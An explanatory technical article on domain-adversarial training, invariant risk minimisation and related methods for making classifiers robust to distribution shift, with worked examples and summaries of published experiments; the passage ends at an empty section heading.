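# Domain-adversarial training, invariant risk minimisation and cross-group contrastive losses as methods for robustness to distribution shift

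## How classifiers fail on new data, and what domain labels can reveal

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as a spam filter or a tool that flags vulnerable functions in source code. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on. Accuracy often drops under such a shift, commonly because the classifier relies on features that do not carry over to the new data, such as the vocabulary of hotel reviews or the naming habits of a few software projects.

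Domain-adversarial training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and cross-group contrastive losses are families of training methods designed to discard such features. They all use an extra annotation that records which source or group each training example came from. A domain is a labelled source with its own distribution, so hotel reviews might form one domain and book reviews another. The IRM literature calls domains "environments". A group is a subset of the data defined by class and some other attribute, such as toxic comments that mention religion.

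These classifiers are neural networks with two parts. An encoder maps the input X to a feature vector Φ(X), called the representation, and a final layer predicts the label Y from Φ(X).

### Ordinary training and shortcuts

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all the training data and selects the function f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

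where n is the number of examples and ℓ is the loss on one example. For classification ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that f gives to the correct class. Domain labels appear nowhere in the formula. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, recalls the case for ERM: if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and one assumes nothing else about that distribution, no method generalises better in the limit of large samples.

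A classifier can lower its average loss by using any correlation that predicts the label in the pooled training data, including correlations that hold only there. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose link to the label changes or disappears elsewhere. Shortcuts work well on held-out data from the training distribution, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) points out, so an ordinary test set does not expose them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

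In some datasets the shortcut is the better predictor because the genuine features are noisier. Models can also rely on a shortcut because it is easier to learn. According to *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), models trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy rely on shortcuts even when a stable feature determines the label exactly, so that the best possible predictor on the training distribution would ignore the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar bias for a simple neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Large networks can make the problem worse. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how a very large network may use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the few that contradict it.

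A correlation in the data does not prove that a trained model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether two language encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, used such correlations after training by ERM on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). For each suspicious pattern, a language model edited examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and the researchers measured how much the predicted probability changed. They confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Both models relied on word overlap between the sentences, but only BERT relied on the patterns associated with contradiction. On a sentiment task, the same procedure found no pattern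 that the model used, so a model trained by ERM does not necessarily use every correlation in its data.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y factors as P(X)·P(Y | X) or as P(Y)·P(X | Y), and researchers usually name a distribution shift by which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Under label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, a forum may attract a higher share of toxic comments than the one that supplied the training data. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. Covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they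 are easy to compute with, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that neither is enough on its own for common tasks.

A shortcut fails when the link between the label and one feature changes, which can happen even when P(Y | X) for the whole input stays the same. A photograph of a cow shows a cow in every country, so the probability of "cow" given the full picture is stable, but the probability of "cow" given a green background varies between countries.

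Label shift disturbs these links too. Suppose a cue agrees with the label 75% of the time in each of two classes. If the classes are equally common, the label has a 75% chance of being positive when the cue is positive and a 25% chance when it is negative. If 90% of the examples are positive, Bayes' rule raises these chances to 96% and 75%. The best prediction for a negative cue therefore changes from negative to positive, although the cue behaves the same way within each class. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a structural difficulty for IRM in tasks where the label gives rise to the text.

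### Adaptation, generalisation and changes in the mix of groups

Methods also differ in what data they can use from the target domain, where the classifier will be deployed. Domain adaptation trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Domain generalisation trains on several labelled domains and uses no target data. This second problem is harder, and it is the realistic one when nobody knows in advance which programming language or text generator the classifier will encounter.

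*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes domain generalisation and subpopulation shift in one notation. Each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d. The training data are a mixture Σ q_d·P_d with weights q_d, and the test data are a mixture with different weights. In domain generalisation the two mixtures have no domain in common, as when a tumour classifier is trained on slides from some hospitals and used at another. In subpopulation shift every test domain was present in training, but the proportions change. The paper's text example is CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels, where the domains are the demographic identities that a comment mentions. Some of the datasets combine the two problems, including a set of Amazon reviews in which each of 2,586 users is a domain.

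Koh and colleagues therefore typically judge domain generalisation by average error on the new domains and subpopulation shift by error on the worst domain. Researchers working on IRM usually state their goal as minimising max R_d(f), the worst case over every domain d that could arise, where R_d(f) is the expected loss of f in domain d. Arjovsky concedes that one inherently noisy domain can dominate this maximum and hide differences in all the others.

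### What a representation can keep constant across domains

An encoder can be trained to leave out features that behave differently across domains. "Behave differently" has at least three meanings in this literature, and each of the three families of methods corresponds roughly to one.

| Constant across domains | In symbols | Method that aims at it | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall distribution of the representation | P(Φ(X)) | Domain-adversarial training | How the representation relates to the label |
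| Its distribution within each class | P(Φ(X) \| Y) | Cross-group contrastive losses | How common each class is |
| The probability of the label given the representation | P(Y \| Φ(X)) | IRM | How often each value of the representation occurs |

The match is loose in places. IRM, for example, requires only that the same final classifier be optimal in every domain, which is slightly weaker than the condition in the table. None of the conditions is useful alone, because an encoder that outputs the same vector for every input satisfies the first two, and also the third if the class frequencies are equal. Practical methods therefore minimise the prediction loss plus λ times a penalty for violating the chosen condition, where the weight λ sets the balance between loss and penalty.

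*On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (Shui, Wang and Gagné, 2021) shows that when every domain has balanced classes, keeping P(Φ(X) | Y) the same across domains implies the other two conditions. If P(Φ(X) | Y) is exactly the same, averaging it over the same class frequencies gives the same P(Φ(X)) in every domain, and Bayes' rule then gives the same P(Y | Φ(X)).

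Averaging P(Y | Φ(X)) over P(Φ(X)) yields P(Y), so the first and third conditions can both hold only if each class is equally common in every domain. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) makes this point formally. Arjovsky describes what happens when class frequencies differ and a method forces the first condition anyway. Half of the source examples and 90% of the target examples are positive. A classifier that is accurate on the source predicts "positive" half of the time, and it must do the same on the target because the representations have the same distribution in both domains. Even if all of those positive predictions are right and the other half of its predictions includes every true negative, its accuracy on the target is 50% + 10% = 60%. (Arjovsky's text gives a ceiling of 20%, which the arithmetic does not support.) Training on the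 source alone would have transferred better.

Requiring a representation to have the same distribution within each class across domains can also fail. Suppose the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and sevens make up a larger share of the 5–9 class in one domain than in another. A representation that preserves the digits' shapes then violates the condition, even though each shape has the same label in every domain. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, conclude that the right condition depends on how the inputs and labels were generated, and that enforcing the wrong one can increase a model's dependence on shortcuts.

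A classifier that succeeds on its training domains can still fail on a new one. Shui and colleagues construct an encoder that satisfies the second and third conditions exactly on two training domains, with no errors, yet misclassifies a share ε of a new domain whose inputs have shifted by ε. Their upper bound on the error in a new domain has three parts: the average error on the training domains, the remaining mismatch between those domains, and the distance from the new domain to its nearest training domain multiplied by a measure of how abruptly the encoder's output changes with its input. Training can reduce this abruptness but not the distance, which depends on where the model is deployed.

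### A two-domain example

This artificial example is small enough to work through by hand. Each text belongs to one of two equally common classes and comes from one of two equally large training domains, A and B. It has two binary features: a genuine cue to the class and a shortcut token, which is a word with no real bearing on the class. Within each class and domain, whether the cue matches the class is independent of whether the token does.

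| Agreement with the label | Domain A | Domain B | A and B pooled | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine cue | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shortcut token | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

If ERM is limited to one feature, it selects the token, which is right 85% of the time on the pooled data, compared with 75% for the cue. In deployment, a classifier using the token is only 10% accurate, far below the 50% expected from chance, while one using the cue would still be 75% accurate.

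A classifier that uses both features does no better. When the cue and the token disagree in the pooled data, the token is right with probability (0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75), or about 65%. The best prediction therefore always follows the token, and accuracy in deployment is again 10%. Minimising the error in the worse of the two training domains also fails, because even in domain B the token is more accurate than the cue (80% against 75%).

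Domain labels reveal that the token is unreliable. Its agreement with the label differs by ten points between A and B, while the cue's is the same in both. The pooled column hides this difference and makes the token look like the better feature. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the common practice of shuffling data from different sources destroys this information. However, a classifier that drops the token loses ten points on data that resemble the training set, so dropping it helps only if the token's link to the label later weakens.

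To make Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues labelled handwritten digits as low or high and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test domain, while one trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test domain. Text classifiers fail similarly. When Grunenwald and colleagues added label-dependent words to three text datasets and then reversed the link between word and label, ERM's accuracy fell from about 81% to between 12% and 42%.

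### Macro-F1 and worst-group accuracy

Plain accuracy can hide failures on rare classes and on small groups, so many of the experiments use other measures.

The F1 score of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of items the classifier assigns to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's members that it finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all classes. If 90% of texts are human-written and a detector labels everything "human", its accuracy is 90%, but its macro-F1 is about 0.47, because its F1 is about 0.95 for the human class and 0 for the machine class.

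Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava compute it over 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight demographic identities. In the two-domain example, class and token together define four groups. A classifier that follows the token averages 85% accuracy on the pooled training data. Its accuracy is 100% in the two groups where the token matches the class and 0% in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A classifier that follows the cue scores 75% in all four groups.

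## Domain-adversarial training: hiding the source from the representation

Domain-adversarial training produces a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) by adding a second classifier, which predicts an example's domain from its representation, and training the encoder to make that prediction fail. The method assumes that whatever distinguishes the domains is irrelevant to the label, and that each class is about equally common in every domain. Reviews of books and of kitchen appliances meet these assumptions if they differ only in the words for the products, but not if customers complain more often about appliances.

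*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the method for images. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) added a fuller theoretical account and experiments on text. Both papers address domain adaptation, but the method is also used for domain generalisation, where the domain classifier learns to tell the training domains apart.

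### Encoder, label classifier and domain classifier

The encoder Φ computes the representation Φ(x). From it the label classifier h predicts the class, and the domain classifier g outputs the probability that the example came from the target domain. Let L_y be the average cross-entropy of h on the labelled source examples, and let L_S and L_T be the average cross-entropy of g on the source and target examples. The objective is

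E(Φ, h, g) = L_y(Φ, h) − λ·[L_S(Φ, g) + L_T(Φ, g)].

Training aims for a saddle point, where Φ and h minimise E while g maximises it. The domain losses enter E with a minus sign, so maximising E over g makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising E over Φ lowers the label loss and raises the domain loss, and λ sets the balance.

The domain loss stays high as g keeps training only if source and target representations have the same distribution. In that case g can do no better than output 1/2 for every example, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A domain classifier that was wrong on every example would not hide the domain, because swapping its two outputs would make it right every time, and further training would soon correct the error.

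### The gradient reversal layer

Standard software for neural networks minimises a single loss by gradient descent, while this objective needs minimisation in some parameters and maximisation in others. Ganin and Lempitsky reconciled the two with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the domain classifier and has no trainable parameters. In the forward pass it leaves the representation unchanged. In the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ. One training step then runs as follows:

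1. The encoder computes representations for a batch that is half source and half target examples.
2. The label classifier predicts the classes of the source half, and the domain classifier predicts the domain of every example.
3. The gradient of the label loss updates the label classifier and the encoder in the usual way.
4. The gradient of the domain loss updates the domain classifier so that it predicts the domain better. At the reversal layer this gradient changes sign, and it then updates the encoder so that the domain becomes harder to predict.

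For example, suppose the representation is a single number z, the domain classifier outputs 1/(1 + exp(−z)) as the probability that an example is from the target domain, and a target example has z = 2. The classifier assigns a probability of 0.88 to the correct domain, and the derivative of its loss with respect to z is −0.12. Ordinary gradient descent would increase z, making the example's domain easier to recognise, but the reversed gradient decreases z towards 0, where the classifier outputs 1/2.

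At the start of training the domain classifier is poor and its gradients are mostly noise. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues therefore increased λ gradually, using the formula

λ(p) = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 by the halfway point. It applied only to the encoder's update, and the domain classifier trained at full strength throughout. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the constant 10, but later work often copies the formula unchanged. A recent case from medical imaging is *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026). After training, the domain classifier has no further use, and the encoder and label classifier together form the finished model.

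### The original experiment on Amazon reviews

Ganin and colleagues tested a small version of DANN on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The network predicted whether the customer gave at least four stars. Each review was a vector of 5,000 features for single words and word pairs, and the network had one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. Each ordered pair of product types formed one adaptation task, for twelve in all. In each task the network received 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews, and was tested on between 3,000 and 6,000 target reviews.

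The baselines were a linear support vector machine, which is a standard classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, and the same network without the domain classifier. Neither used the unlabelled target reviews. The researchers selected λ from nine fixed values between 0.01 and 1. They had no target labels for this choice, so for each setting they used the trained model to label the target reviews, trained a second model on those labels, and scored the setting by the second model's accuracy on held-out source reviews.

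They repeated the experiment on features from a marginalised stacked denoising autoencoder (mSDA). This older method learns features from unlabelled text by reconstructing inputs from corrupted copies. The averages over the twelve tasks are:

| Mean target accuracy | Word features | mSDA features |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | 76.3% | 81.3% |
| Same network without the domain classifier | 76.1% | 80.3% |
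| Support vector machine | 76.0% | 80.2% |

On word features, DANN beat the plain network in nine tasks, tied in one and lost in two, with differences between −1.4 and +2.2 points. A significance test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was the better method. But its average gain was only 0.2 points, whereas switching from word features to mSDA features raised the plain network's score by more than four points. Using DANN with mSDA features added another point, mostly from two tasks with electronics as the target.

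The gains on images were much larger. With synthetic house numbers as the source and photographs of real ones as the target, DANN closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between training on the source alone and training on labelled target data. The method is known more for image results like this than for the text experiment.

### The bound behind the method

Ganin and colleagues derived DANN from a theorem about classifiers that train on one domain and predict on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in a class H satisfies

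ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + β,

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source and the target. The divergence d measures how differently the inputs of the two domains are distributed, as far as classifiers in H can detect. For any two classifiers in H, one can compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs, and d is twice the largest such difference. The joint error β is the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) that any single classifier h* in H achieves. A version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

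The bound follows from combining three inequalities. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d/2 higher on the target than on the source. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

A domain classifier can estimate the divergence without class labels. If the best available domain classifier has error rate e, a common estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 at chance and 2 when the classifier separates the domains perfectly. DANN applies the bound to the representation instead of the raw input. The label loss lowers the source error, and the reversed gradient lowers the divergence. The argument holds only if the domain classifier can represent any disagreement between two label classifiers.

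The training objective has no term for the joint error β, because measuring β would require target labels. β is constant when the features are fixed, but DANN changes the features during training, and β changes with them. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which β rises from 0 to its worst value. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with a positive label above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with a positive label below 3/2. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies every example in both domains correctly, so β = 0.

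If the encoder adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But positive examples now lie above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always sum to 1, and a classifier with no source error misclassifies the entire target. The classes are equally common in both domains, so the failure comes only from matching source examples with target examples of the opposite class.

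The Amazon experiment also suggests that divergence alone is a poor guide to target accuracy. The mSDA features made the product types easier to tell apart than the raw word features did, yet they gave higher target accuracy. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory. The result is compatible with the bound if mSDA lowered the source error or β by more than it raised the divergence, but checking this requires labelled target data.

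### Why the shortcut survives in the two-domain example

In the two-domain example, the shortcut token agrees with the label 90% of the time in A and 80% in B. The genuine cue agrees with it 75% of the time in both. Since the classes are balanced, the token is positive in half of the texts in each domain (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 in A, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 in B). A domain classifier that receives only the token is therefore right half the time. The domain loss does not train the encoder to remove the token, and accuracy in deployment is still 10%.

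A representation that contains both features reveals a little about the domain. The cue and the token agree in 70% of the texts in A and 65% of those in B, so the best domain classifier reaches 52.5% accuracy. Removing either feature would lower this to 50%, but removing the token raises the label loss by about 0.21, compared with only about 0.07 for the cue. The weak pressure from the domain loss therefore favours discarding the genuine cue.

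A domain classifier that also receives the true label can use the token to help tell the domains apart. Among positive texts, the token is positive 90% of the time in A and 80% in B. If the classifier guesses A when the token matches the label and B when it does not, it is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. The cue does not improve this accuracy, because its distribution given the label is the same in both domains.

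This signal favours removing the right feature, but it is very weak. Erasing the token raises the domain classifier's loss from 0.683 to 0.693 in each domain, a total of 0.02, while the label loss rises by 0.21. Erasing the token therefore lowers the objective only if λ exceeds about 10, and the standard schedule never goes above 1. In real data, a shortcut whose reliability varies more between domains would give a stronger signal.

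### Class-conditional variants

Class-conditional versions of DANN match the representation across domains within each class instead of overall. The domain classifier can take the label as an additional input, or each class can have its own domain classifier. This is straightforward in domain generalisation because every training domain has labels.

In domain adaptation, the target data has no labels, so methods usually use the model's predictions instead. For example, the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) multiplies the representation by each predicted class probability and passes all the products to the domain classifier, which therefore receives the representation together with a guess at the label.

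Guessed target labels can reproduce the problem they are meant to solve. Suppose A is the labelled source in the two-domain example, B is the unlabelled target, and the label classifier follows the token. Within each predicted class, the token then has the same value in every text from both domains, so it carries no information about the domain. The domains differ only in the cue, which agrees with the predictions in 70% of A and 65% of B. Conditioning on these predictions therefore leaves the adversary able to detect the cue but not the token. The guesses help only when the classifier already transfers reasonably well.

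### The limit when class rates differ

In Arjovsky's example, matched representations cap target accuracy at 60%. This is an instance of a general limit that can be derived in a few steps.

If Φ(X) has the same distribution in two domains, the label classifier, which receives only Φ(X), predicts "positive" at the same rate r in both. Let the true rates of positive examples be p_S and p_T. A classifier that predicts "positive" at rate r when the true rate is p is wrong on a fraction of at least |r − p| of the examples. The two error rates therefore sum to at least |r − p_S| + |r − p_T|, which is at least |p_S − p_T| by the triangle inequality.

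If 50% of source examples and 20% of target examples are positive, the error rates in the two domains sum to at least 30 percentage points. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts "positive" 50% of the time in both domains, so it is wrong on at least 30% of the target. Predicting "positive" 35% of the time makes the minimum error 15% in each domain. No prediction rate brings the sum below 30 points, so at least one domain has an error of 15% or more, even if the original inputs determine every label exactly.

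Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the limit in this form. Their subject is fairness between demographic groups, where some definitions of fairness require equal rates of positive predictions. Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound for domain adaptation that also covers imperfect matching:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½·(J_Y − J_Φ)², provided that J_Y ≥ J_Φ,

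where J_Y and J_Φ are the Jensen–Shannon distances, a measure of difference between distributions, for the labels and for the representations. This version is often much looser. With rates of 50% and 20% and perfectly matched representations it guarantees a total error of only about 4 points, compared with 30 from the direct argument.

The direct argument also extends to imperfect matching. If the best possible domain classifier has accuracy a on equally large domains, the predicted rates can differ by at most 2a − 1, so the errors sum to at least |p_S − p_T| − (2a − 1). With label rates of 50% and 20%, a perfect label classifier is possible only if the best domain classifier's accuracy is at least 65%, so driving that accuracy down to chance is the wrong target.

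Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in DANN models that transferred between three datasets of digit images with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose sharply in fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, even though source accuracy kept improving. They saw the same pattern on datasets they had artificially unbalanced. The limit predicts this decline, but a rising joint error β could also produce it.

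### Correcting for class rates

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) show in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that the Jensen–Shannon limit also applies to CDAN, because matching representations together with predictions still forces the predicted class rates to agree across domains. They correct for this by weighting each source example of class y by w_y = P_T(y)/P_S(y), so that the weighted source has the same class rates as the target. DANN then matches the target to the weighted source.

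The target's class rates are unknown, but they can be estimated from the classifier's error rates on the source and its predictions on the target. Suppose half of the source is positive and the classifier recognises 90% of each class. On the target, it predicts "positive" for 26% of examples. If its error rates are the same there, the positive rate p satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, which gives p = 20%. The weights are then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for positive examples and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for negative ones. With many classes, this becomes a system of linear equations. Solving it directly is unstable on small samples, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues use a constrained least-squares fit.

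Their corrected versions of DANN and CDAN outperformed the originals, with the largest gains where class rates differed most between the domains. The estimated weights are exact only if the representation already has the same distribution within each class in both domains, which is what the training is meant to achieve, so they may be wrong early in training.

When all the training domains have labels, a simpler correction is to resample the data so that every class is equally common in each domain. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared this with DANN and many other methods on three text tasks: finding mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting patients' deaths from clinical notes, and detecting hate speech. Each task used data from two sources. In training, one class was about four times as common in one source as in the other, so a model that recognised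 the source could use it as a shortcut. The researchers reversed this ratio in the test data. They tried 16 random settings for each method and ran the best one with five random seeds.

| Method | Mean worst-group accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.57 |
| DANN | 0.57 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 0.56 |
| Repeating examples of rare combinations | 0.64 |
| Discarding examples of common combinations | 0.65 |

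Plain DANN failed because the proportion of positives differed sharply between the sources. Classes and sources were both balanced overall, so a ratio of four to one meant that the positive rate was 20% in one source and 80% in the other. Exact matching would then have forced the error rates on the two sources to sum to at least 60 percentage points. Tan and colleagues selected settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so their settings probably matched the sources only loosely.

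The class-conditional variant does not have this limit, and it targets the condition that Tan and colleagues derive as the right one for this shift, but on average it did not improve on ERM. It did better for drug abuse (0.87 against 0.83) and worse for hate speech (0.45 against 0.51). The researchers observed that representations from the two sources remained visibly separate and that distribution-matching methods did not easily remove the gap. Resampling changes the data directly, so it does not depend on adversarial training, which may fail to converge, but it becomes impractical when there are many sources and some combinations of source and class are very rare.

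### Does invariance discard useful information?

A more general objection is that features that differ between domains may still help predict the label. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) support this objection with two theorems in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*. One shows that if a representation has the same joint distribution with the label in every training domain, it carries the same amount of information about the label in each, and no more than the inputs of the least informative domain contain. Suppose that long reviews determine a balanced binary label completely, which is 1 bit of information, while short reviews provide only 0.4 bits. The invariant representation then carries at most 0.4 bits in both domains, so it loses at least 0.6 bits on the long reviews. DANN matches only the overall distribution of the representation, so the theorem applies to it only when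 the joint distribution with the label also matches.

In the other theorem, which concerns the target, Long and colleagues compare the features in an intermediate layer with the invariant features that later layers compute from them. The lowest cross-entropy any classifier can reach on the target is higher with the invariant features, by at least the amount of label information that the later layers removed.

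This argument is weak because "any classifier" in the theorem includes the best possible classifiers for the target, and finding those would require target labels. In the two-domain example, the token agrees with the label only 10% of the time in deployment, so a classifier that reversed it would be 90% accurate and would beat the cue. By the theorem's measure, removing the token therefore loses useful information. But a classifier trained on A and B learns to follow the token and is wrong 90% of the time in deployment. Whether discarded information would have helped depends on whether its link to the label is the same in the target as in training, which the theorem does not determine. Long and colleagues recognise the danger in practice, since their method models several clusters of features per class and perturbs the units it identifies as carrying shortcuts.

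Other researchers keep the adversarial loss but apply it only to certain layers. *Self-Paced Collaborative and Adversarial Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) trains the lower layers to preserve differences between domains and only the higher layers to remove them. This keeps target-specific features from being removed early, but the final classifier still receives the invariant features.

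Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that each additional domain adds constraints on the representation, so the information about the label that survives exact class-conditional matching can only stay the same or fall. In their image experiments with a fixed training budget, accuracy on unseen domains rose and then declined as they added training domains. The initial rise fits the original case for invariance, since more varied domains expose more shortcuts. Their alternative divides the network into several expert modules and matches representations only between domains that use the same module. A routing component selects the modules based on the input itself, so the model can also process examples from unseen domains.

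## Invariant risk minimisation: one classifier that is optimal in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains an encoder so that one final classifier is the best in every training domain. If the best classifier for hotel reviews weights a feature more heavily than the best classifier for book reviews does, the encoder must drop or change that feature.

IRM assumes that a shortcut's link to the label varies between the training domains, while that of the genuine features stays the same. It therefore does not penalise a shortcut that is equally reliable in all the training domains, and it may remove a genuine feature whose reliability varies between them.

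### From invariant causal prediction to IRM

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding the causes of a variable Y from data collected under several experimental conditions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some set of variables predicts Y by the same rule in every condition. In the linear case the rule is

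Y = μ + γ·X + ε,

where γ is non-zero only for the variables in the set, and the noise ε is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every condition. The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption as long as no experiment intervenes on Y itself.

For every subset of the variables, the method fits a regression and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all conditions. It then reports the variables that appear in every subset that passes. With high probability these are all causes, although the list may be incomplete. In gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of one gene varied more under intervention than without it, so a model with no predictors failed the test. Adding a second gene's activity to the regression made the difference no longer significant. If all the conditions are identical, even the empty subset passes, so the method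 reports no causes.

This procedure does not suit text or images, because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, exceeding a billion at 30, and a single pixel is not a plausible cause of a label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learned a representation instead of choosing among given variables. They also relaxed the condition, and a small regression problem shows why. A cause X₁ has variance v, Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance v, and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. In one domain v = 10 and in the other v = 20.

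| Regression of Y on | Weights when v = 10 | Weights when v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in both domains. Invariant causal prediction rejects this regression because its errors have a larger variance in the second domain. A method that matches the distribution of the representation across domains also rejects it, because X₁ varies more in the second domain. IRM accepts the regression because IRM requires only that the best prediction rule stay the same.

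### The two-level problem

In symbols, IRM looks for an encoder Φ and a classifier w that

minimise Σ_d R_d(w∘Φ), subject to: in every training domain d, no other classifier w̄ gives a lower R_d(w̄∘Φ).

Here w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w, and R_d is the expected loss in domain d. For squared error and for cross-entropy with two classes, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that the average label E[Y | Φ(X) = h] be the same in any two domains where the representation value h occurs.

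The constraint applies only to representation values that occur in more than one domain. An encoder could therefore satisfy it by recording which domain each text came from, since the classifier could then apply a separate rule to each domain. Domain-adversarial training penalises such an encoder, but IRM does not.

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own optimisation. When training changes the encoder, the best classifier in each domain changes too. An exact method would have to solve one inner problem per domain at every step and compute how each solution depends on the encoder, which is impractical for a neural network.

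### The IRMv1 penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. The most obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each domain, can become very large near the correct solution. Suppose the representation in the regression problem contains X₁ and c·X₂. When v = 10, the best weight on the second feature is 0.909/c, which grows without limit as c approaches 0. This penalty therefore drives gradient descent away from the solution just before the encoder removes X₂ completely.

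The derivative of the loss with respect to w avoids this difficulty because it changes smoothly with the encoder and, for a convex loss, is zero exactly when w is optimal. But the scale of the representation is arbitrary. Halving Φ and doubling w reduces the derivative without changing any prediction, so training could shrink the penalty without making the encoder any more invariant.

IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, removes this freedom by fixing w at the number 1. The encoder then outputs the prediction itself. For two classes this is a logit z, which the function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts to a probability. The objective is

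Σ_d [R_d(Φ) + λ·(∂R_d(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)²].

The "dummy" classifier w multiplies every logit by the same factor. If the derivative of a domain's loss with respect to w is negative, more confident predictions would lower that loss, and if it is positive, less confident ones would. The penalty is zero when the overall confidence is right in every domain. It cannot be zero if the model relies on a shortcut whose reliability varies between domains, because any fixed confidence in the shortcut is too low in some domains and too high in others.

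When λ = 0, the objective is the same as ERM's. In practice, each derivative is a noisy estimate from a small random batch of examples, and squaring it would inflate the penalty by the variance of the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the derivatives from two independent batches of the same domain.

### The penalty in the two-domain example

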